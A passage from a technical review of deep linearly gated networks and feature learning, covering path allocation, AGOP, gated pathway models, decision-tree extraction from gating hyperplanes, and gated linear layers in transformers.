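With 16 units per layer, a network with frozen random gates approximates the infinite-width kernel poorly. It has only a few gating lines in random positions, and the wiggles on the slow half may just reflect those positions. Frozen random gates also did much worse than infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. A fairer test would freeze the random gates of a much wider network or run the exact kernel on the same data, but the authors report neither. The frozen DLGN also has about half as many trainable weights as the full DLGN. This probably matters less, because the ReLU network also lacks a second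 set of weights and converged as fast as the full DLGN.

The argument about ReLU networks also has a gap. "Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks" counts paths in the ReLU network directly, so the imbalance between the halves was observed there too. But it infers from the similar look of the kernel plots and the learned functions that the cause is the same as in the DLGN. It doesn't measure the similarity numerically, and very different sets of gates can produce similar overlaps.

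### More paths for easier regions

Yadav and colleagues generalise from the circle and conjecture that gradient descent allocates paths as resources, moving their active regions during training preferentially towards the parts of the input space where the target is simpler.

Lakshminarayanan and coauthors tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. The first five classes, from T-shirts to coats, kept their labels. They split each of the other five, from sandals to ankle boots, into five clusters of images and assigned the labels 6 to 10 at random to the 25 clusters. To classify a sandal, a network had to identify which kind of sandal it was and learn the arbitrary label for that kind. They trained networks with five layers of 128 units and averaged the results over three runs. In the DLGN, the average number of active paths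 was consistently higher for the easy, unchanged classes than for the hard, relabelled ones.

The easy and hard classes also differ in their images. Coats and pullovers fill most of the frame, while sandals and sneakers leave much of it black, and this alone might affect how many gates are on. Scrambling the labels of the clothes instead of the shoes would test this, but Yadav and colleagues report no such run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the images. The circle doesn't have this problem, because its two halves differ only in the target.

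"Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks" calls the tendency an "innate weakness of gradient descent", since the easier job gets more resources. Whether it is a weakness depends on what additional paths contribute, which the paper doesn't examine. In the wide limit with fixed gates, the NTK of an input with itself is proportional to its number of active paths, and a larger value means that the error at that input falls faster. So more paths probably mean faster learning, but not necessarily more capacity to fit a complicated function. On the circle, every gating line of the DLGN crosses the top half once and the bottom half once (unless it lies exactly along the border), so both halves have the same number of places where the output can jump, no matter how much their path counts differ.

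The snapshots also don't show whether the gathering of paths in the slow half helped the network learn there or resulted from that learning, since the network may already have fitted much of that half by epoch 3. Showing that the allocation does harm would require evening it out and getting a better network, which the paper leaves to future work. In the 2025 sequel, Banerjee and colleagues describe the movement differently, as boundaries between labels attracting the gating hyperplanes.

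### Two other accounts of feature learning

#### The average gradient outer product

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, describe learned features without mentioning gates. Let W be the weights of a layer in a trained network and h the layer's input. They propose that

WᵀW ∝ average over the training examples of (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ

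where the gradient is with respect to h, not with respect to the weights as in the NTK. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). In the first layer, its diagonal records how strongly the output responds to each input number, squared and averaged over the data. If the output depends on x only through ⟨w, x⟩, every gradient is a multiple of w, and the matrix picks out exactly that direction.

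They trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 tabular datasets. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85, even after they reduced the influence of the starting point by initializing the first layer near zero and subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones. In *How do neural networks learn features from data?*, Radhakrishnan (2024) reports that the AGOP also captures features in convolutional networks and large language models, a much wider range than anyone has covered with the overlap kernel.

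The Recursive Feature Machine uses the same matrix, the AGOP, to learn features for a kernel method. It fits an ordinary kernel predictor, computes the predictor's AGOP, uses a power of that matrix to stretch the inputs along the directions that matter most to the predictor, and fits the kernel again. Repeating this a few times adapts the kernel to the data. In *FACT*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues compared the methods on 120 tabular datasets. Average accuracy was 85.10% for the Recursive Feature Machine and 83.71% for the same type of kernel without the stretching. *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* (Follain and Bach, 2025) also trains a kernel method that learns which projections of the data to use, and it outperforms standard kernel regression. So the important distinction is between fixed and learned kernels, and a kernel machine can use either.

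The proportionality began as an educated guess. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved it only for special training schemes, such as training one layer at a time from zero. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed settings in which it provably fails, and derived a replacement. When training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, and multiplying that equation by Wᵀ gives an exact formula for WᵀW. The formula holds at the end of training but doesn't explain how the weights reached their final values.

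The AGOP account also predicts a preference for what is easy. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on images that each joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to an MNIST digit, it relied mainly on the digit. This preference is for certain parts of the input, whereas the path account concerns regions of the input space. The circle shows the difference, though none of these papers makes the comparison. Gates can single out the top half of the circle, but the first-layer AGOP cannot, because a linear stretching of the plane treats each point and its opposite alike.

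#### Races between gated pathways

*Make Haste Slowly* is closer to the work on paths. For a given task, it looks for a gated deep linear network that has only a few pathways and learns the same way as a ReLU network, and then solves the simpler network's training mathematically.

In the paper's first example, four points form an XOR pattern in two dimensions, which no straight line can separate, but a third dimension separates the two labels with a gap of 2Δ. One gated network uses this gap and has two pathways, one for each label, while another uses the XOR pattern and has four, one for each point. A ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever of the two learned faster. When Δ was below about √(2/3), or 0.82, it adopted the non-linear solution, even though a linear one exists whenever Δ is above zero.

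In a larger task, the network had to list an object's properties, some of which depended on which of three contexts the network was given. The matching gated network had one pathway that was always on and three that were each on in two of the three contexts. No unit specialised in a single context, because pathways that are on for more of the data learn faster. A similar effect could explain the circle, where a gate covering the whole slow half receives consistent gradients from many points, but nobody has tested this.

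The gates in these matching networks are constant from the start of training, but *Make Haste Slowly* still describes the pathways as learning features, because the weights in each pathway align with the structure of its data. Yadav and colleagues write that no feature learning can happen with frozen gates. Both statements can be true, because Yadav's group identifies features with the regions where paths are active, while *Make Haste Slowly* also counts what the weights do inside those regions. The results are also compatible, because the constant gates in *Make Haste Slowly* suit the task, like the gates copied from trained networks in 2020, while the frozen gates on the circle were random.

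The method depends on finding a small set of suitable gates. Lakshminarayanan and coauthors acknowledge that a matching network with many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the ReLU network. When they added a second hidden layer, individual training runs began to vary, and the gated network matched only the typical course of learning.

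## Reading the features of a trained network

A DLGN may have a million paths, but their regions all come from a much smaller set of gating hyperplanes, one for each hidden unit. The trained weights give these hyperplanes exactly. Banerjee and colleagues used the hyperplanes to build a decision tree and checked whether training moves them to where the labels change.

### The hyperplane behind each unit

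A unit's row of V_ℓ, the product of the gating matrices up to its layer, gives its hyperplane. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a small DLGN that has two inputs, two layers and biases. Its first-layer units compute −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 and x₁ − x₂ − 1. One second-layer unit weights these by 2 and −2, which gives

2(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) − 2(x₁ − x₂ − 1) = −4x₁ − 2x₂ + 6

so its gate is on where 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. This is the same kind of statement as for a first-layer unit, and it would be no more complicated in the fiftieth layer.

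With only two inputs, each gate can be drawn as a shaded half of the plane. Yadav and colleagues drew all 80 gates of the DLGN they trained on the circle, before and after training. From these drawings, they found that three of the four last-layer units they singled out were on in roughly the slow half. The last layer's gates also cluster more than those of earlier layers. Because the architecture gives late units the same kind of feature as early ones, they attribute the clustering to gradient descent.

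They contrast this global view with saliency maps, a common way of explaining image classifiers. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. It describes the network near one image, and the map for another may look quite different. Banerjee and colleagues add that explanations based on local approximations don't guarantee that the highlighted feature matters to the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, among several methods that can produce plausible explanations even of randomly initialised networks.

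This last problem still partly applies to exact hyperplanes, since those of an untrained DLGN are just as easy to write down. To show that the hyperplanes reflect learning, one needs to know where they should end up and compare that with where they started. The ICLR experiments do this with labels whose boundaries are known in advance.

### Labels from an oblique decision tree

Banerjee and colleagues start with a measure of how sharply labels change across a surface. Let the labels be +1 or −1, let R be a connected region of the input space, and let the surface f(x) = 0 cut through it. The local discontinuity coefficient is

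γ(R, f) = ½ |μ₊ − μ₋|

where μ₊ is the average label of the points in R on the side where f is positive, and μ₋ is the average on the other side. If 90% of the points on one side are positive and 20% on the other, the averages are 0.8 and −0.6, and γ is 0.7. It is 1 if the surface separates the labels perfectly within R, and 0 if both sides have the same mix. A region where γ is large is called the scope of the discontinuity.

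The labels come from an oblique decision tree of depth four. Each of its 15 internal nodes checks which side of a hyperplane the input lies on and sends it left or right, until the input reaches one of 16 leaves and receives that leaf's label. The hyperplanes are all perpendicular to one another, the leaves receive equal shares of the data, and any two leaves with the same parent node have opposite labels.

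Greedy learners such as CART, the classic decision tree algorithm, fail on such a tree. CART chooses the split that best separates the labels, makes it the root, and repeats the process on each side. But the true root only determines which test comes next and does not separate the labels by itself. Each side has four positive and four negative leaves, so γ over the whole space is 0.

A bottom node's test carries some information on its own, because it decides the label for the eighth of the points that reach it. The best single hyperplane through the origin is therefore an equal blend of the eight bottom tests. It agrees with each of them on ½ + arcsin(1/√8)/π of the points, which makes it 61.5% accurate. A greedy learner that could use slanted hyperplanes would tend to choose this blend, which isn't one of the tree's tests. CART can only test one input number at a time and does worse.

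### Where the gating hyperplanes go

In the main experiment, Lakshminarayanan and coauthors drew 30,000 points from the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled them with such a tree, and trained a DLGN with four layers of 20 units. They then measured the distance from each of the 80 gating hyperplanes to each node's hyperplane. If v and z are the two hyperplanes' weight lists, rescaled to length 1, the distance is the smaller of ‖v − z‖ and ‖v + z‖. It is 0 for identical hyperplanes and √2, about 1.41, for perpendicular ones. A distance of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 17 degrees.

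Before training, the gating hyperplane nearest to each node was between 1.17 and 1.28 away, about what you would expect by chance in 100 dimensions. After training, it was between 0.05 and 0.10 away for all 15 nodes. Thirteen of the 80 hyperplanes ended within 0.3 of the root, even though the root's test is useless to a greedy learner.

The authors also ran a DLGN with 100 units per layer and smaller versions of the two variants, DLGN-SF, which learns the hyperplanes directly, and DLGN-VT, which gives each path a free value. Their distance tables yield these counts of hyperplanes within 0.3 of a node:

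| Network | Gating hyperplanes | Near the root | Near its 2 children | Near the 4 nodes below | Near the 8 bottom nodes | Near no node | Nodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLGN, 20 per layer | 80 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 44 | 0 |
| DLGN, 100 per layer | 400 | 27 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 359 | 4 |
| DLGN-SF, 10 per layer | 40 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 25 | 0 |
| DLGN-VT, 10 per layer | 40 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 1 |

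Banerjee and colleagues conjecture that label discontinuities attract gating hyperplanes during SGD in proportion to their scope, meaning the largest region in which γ is 1. The root's test affects every point, while each bottom test affects only an eighth of them, so the root should attract the most hyperplanes.

The attraction is hard to doubt in these runs, at least for the hyperplanes that moved. But in three of the four networks, more than half of all hyperplanes ended near no node, and the paper doesn't say what they do. It notes that first-layer hyperplanes move little in an ordinary DLGN, which may explain some of these cases.

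The claim about scope has weaker support. In DLGN-SF, one hyperplane ended up near the root, the same number as at every other node. This may be because the network has fewer units, only 40. But late units in an ordinary DLGN also share the weights of earlier layers, which could make their hyperplanes move together and partly explain the surplus at the root. Training a DLGN-SF with 20 or 100 units per layer would help to separate the two explanations.

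#### How a network could find the root

The paper's explanation is that the other gates on a path restrict a unit to a smaller region of the space, and in some of these regions the root's test happens to separate the labels well. Gradient descent can then learn the root's hyperplane there as it would any good linear classifier. Once one gate matches a true boundary, the remaining problem is easier, and other gates can match theirs.

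On this account, the layers of a DLGN matter because each one narrows the region in which the others apply. A leaf of a depth-four tree is an intersection of four half-spaces, and so is the region of a path through four layers. With fewer layers, no unit would have a narrow enough region, and more layers would be unnecessary. Four layers worked best in the paper's experiments, which only tried three, four and five.

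Lakshminarayanan and coauthors expect width to help, because doubling it multiplies the number of paths by 2^L and makes it more likely that some path starts in a useful region. But the network with 100 units per layer found the root 27 times and missed four other nodes, whose nearest hyperplanes were 0.38 to 0.68 away. They attribute this to the greedy behavior of gradient descent, which pushes many units towards the same feature, and say that this harms accuracy on new data. They do not prove the mechanism and leave a proof to future work.

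#### Boundaries and smooth regions

In 2024, the group described training as finding half-spaces that contain smooth regions of the target. This can be consistent with an attraction to label boundaries. A gate whose hyperplane lies along a boundary is active on only one side of it, where the labels are simpler than they are overall. For instance, each side of the tree's root needs only a tree of depth three.

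The descriptions still predict different things. The 2025 conjecture is about where a hyperplane lies, while the 2024 one is also about which side of it the gate is on. The balanced tree can't test the 2024 conjecture, because no leaf is simpler than another. The circle is little use for testing the 2025 conjecture, because its target varies smoothly and the coefficient γ is defined for two labels. A tree with many small leaves on one side of the root and a single large leaf on the other would test both conjectures.

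### Building a tree from the hyperplanes

If the root attracts the most hyperplanes, the largest cluster should reveal it. Banerjee and colleagues turn this into a procedure for recovering the tree:

1. Train a DLGN on the data.
2. Multiply out the gating matrices to get all mL hyperplanes.
3. Cluster the hyperplanes with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and sets isolated ones aside.
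4. Make the centre of the largest cluster the tree's root, and split the data along it.
5. Repeat the procedure on each half, with a newly trained DLGN, to find the next nodes.
6. Stop when a subset is too small or has only one label, and give the leaf the majority label.

The new training runs are necessary because most of the lower nodes have only one or two hyperplanes nearby in the first network, and these can't be distinguished from the 44 strays. After the split, each child is the root of its own smaller tree and should attract the largest cluster of hyperplanes in turn. A full tree of depth four takes 15 DLGNs, but training them takes only about four times as much computation as training one, since the networks at each level divide the data among them. The abstract says the tree's parameters are extracted from "the parameters of a DLGN", which makes it sound as if one network were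 enough.

The authors do this to show that they understand the DLGN's parameters well enough to reuse them in a completely different kind of model, without retraining the finished tree. They don't propose it as a new way to learn trees.

They tested the procedure on three datasets, each labelled by a tree of depth four. The comparison below includes support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear or kernel classifiers, and disjunctive normal networks, which are designed to be able to represent such a tree exactly. Zan-DT learns all the nodes of an oblique tree together.

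| Method (test accuracy, %) | 20 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLGN | 96.1 | 94.3 | 65.1 |
| Tree extracted from DLGNs | 93.1 | 88.2 | 62.5 |
| ReLU network | 90.6 | 82.3 | 62.1 |
| Disjunctive normal network | 89.8 | 74.8 | 61.6 |
| Zan-DT | 84.9 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Kernel SVM | 76.5 | 66.8 | 62.3 |
| Linear SVM | 63.4 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| CART | 57.3 | 54.5 | 51.5 |

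In 20 and 100 dimensions the extracted tree beats the ReLU network, and the authors report that its hyperplanes closely match the true ones. This is good evidence that the clusters correspond to the true hyperplanes, as intended.

In 500 dimensions, almost every method, including the extracted tree, scores close to the 61.5% of the best single hyperplane. These methods have probably found little more than the blend of bottom tests. Even the DLGN is only a few points better. The training set had 50,000 points, or 100 per dimension, compared with 1,000 per dimension in the easiest dataset.

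Labels made of half-spaces suit a model made of half-spaces, but this can't be the whole reason for the DLGN's lead. The disjunctive normal network suits them just as well and trails the DLGN by almost 20 points in 100 dimensions. However, the experiment used only one tree for each number of dimensions, and the authors tried far more combinations of settings for the DLGN than for the ReLU network, which they describe as sensitive to its settings. The kernel SVM used standard kernels, not the NTK, so the experiment doesn't directly test the theory that networks behave like their NTK.

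### Results on real tables

The 20 tabular datasets each have two classes, and range from 100 to 396,000 training examples and from 7 to 2,400 columns. The DLGN had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 12 of them. Random forests, which average many ordinary decision trees, did so on 11. The kernel SVM beat the DLGN on one dataset, tied on one and lost on the other 18. Banerjee and colleagues take this as a sign that feature learning is useful on real data, but the median margin was only 1.2 points. The largest was 14.3 points, on forest cover data.

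They report no extracted trees for these datasets, so we don't know whether the gating hyperplanes form clusters on real data, which may have no clean boundaries. This seems to me the most important missing experiment for anyone who wants to use the method.

 

### What stays hard to read

Banerjee and colleagues call a model mechanistically interpretable if its output is exactly a sum of simple components. The DLGN meets this definition, but a person may still be unable to follow what it does. The network in the main experiment has 80 hyperplanes and 160,000 paths. If half the units in each layer are on, 10,000 paths contribute to a single output, each with its own value. Tree extraction avoids this difficulty by ignoring the value network and taking the leaf labels from the training data. It shows that the gates are readable, but not how to interpret the way the network combines them.

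A hyperplane can also be explicit without meaning anything to a person. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gate over the whole image has 3,072 weights, which need not resemble any object or texture. Tables with a dozen columns are easier to interpret, but a weighted sum of all the columns is still harder to understand than a test of one column. The authors also replaced categories with code numbers before training, so some weights multiply an arbitrary code.

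The evidence for ReLU networks is indirect. The hyperplanes of their first-layer units could be compared with the tree's in the same way, but the paper reports no such comparison. In deeper layers the boundaries bend, so there is no single hyperplane to compare. The advantage of large ReLU networks on images may come from something that a DLGN leaves out.

### Gated linear units in language models

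A related design now exists for transformers, the networks behind language models. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces the feedforward layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. In the basic form of the new layer, a gating network scores a large pool of neurons and selects the eight with the highest scores. If z is the layer's input, the output is

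Σ gᵢ ⟨aᵢ, z⟩ bᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected neurons, gᵢ is a neuron's score, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its input and output weights. As in a DLGN, everything is linear once the gates are fixed. But z is itself the product of earlier layers, so the gates don't correspond to half-spaces of the original input.

Here the linear units don't seem to reduce accuracy. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, Schug measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2. Making the neurons non-linear raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1. The layer was also competitive with standard designs that used the same amount of computation.

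To interpret the gates, Schug compared the selections for different tokens in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the selections for names resembled one another, but "wore" had no close or related neighbours. Replacing the gates for one noun with those for another shifted the model's predictions only moderately towards the adjective that went with the second noun. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large model.

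The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This has proven difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which takes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in ordinary networks are already understandable. If so, there is less reason to accept a DLGN's lower accuracy on images in exchange for readable gates.
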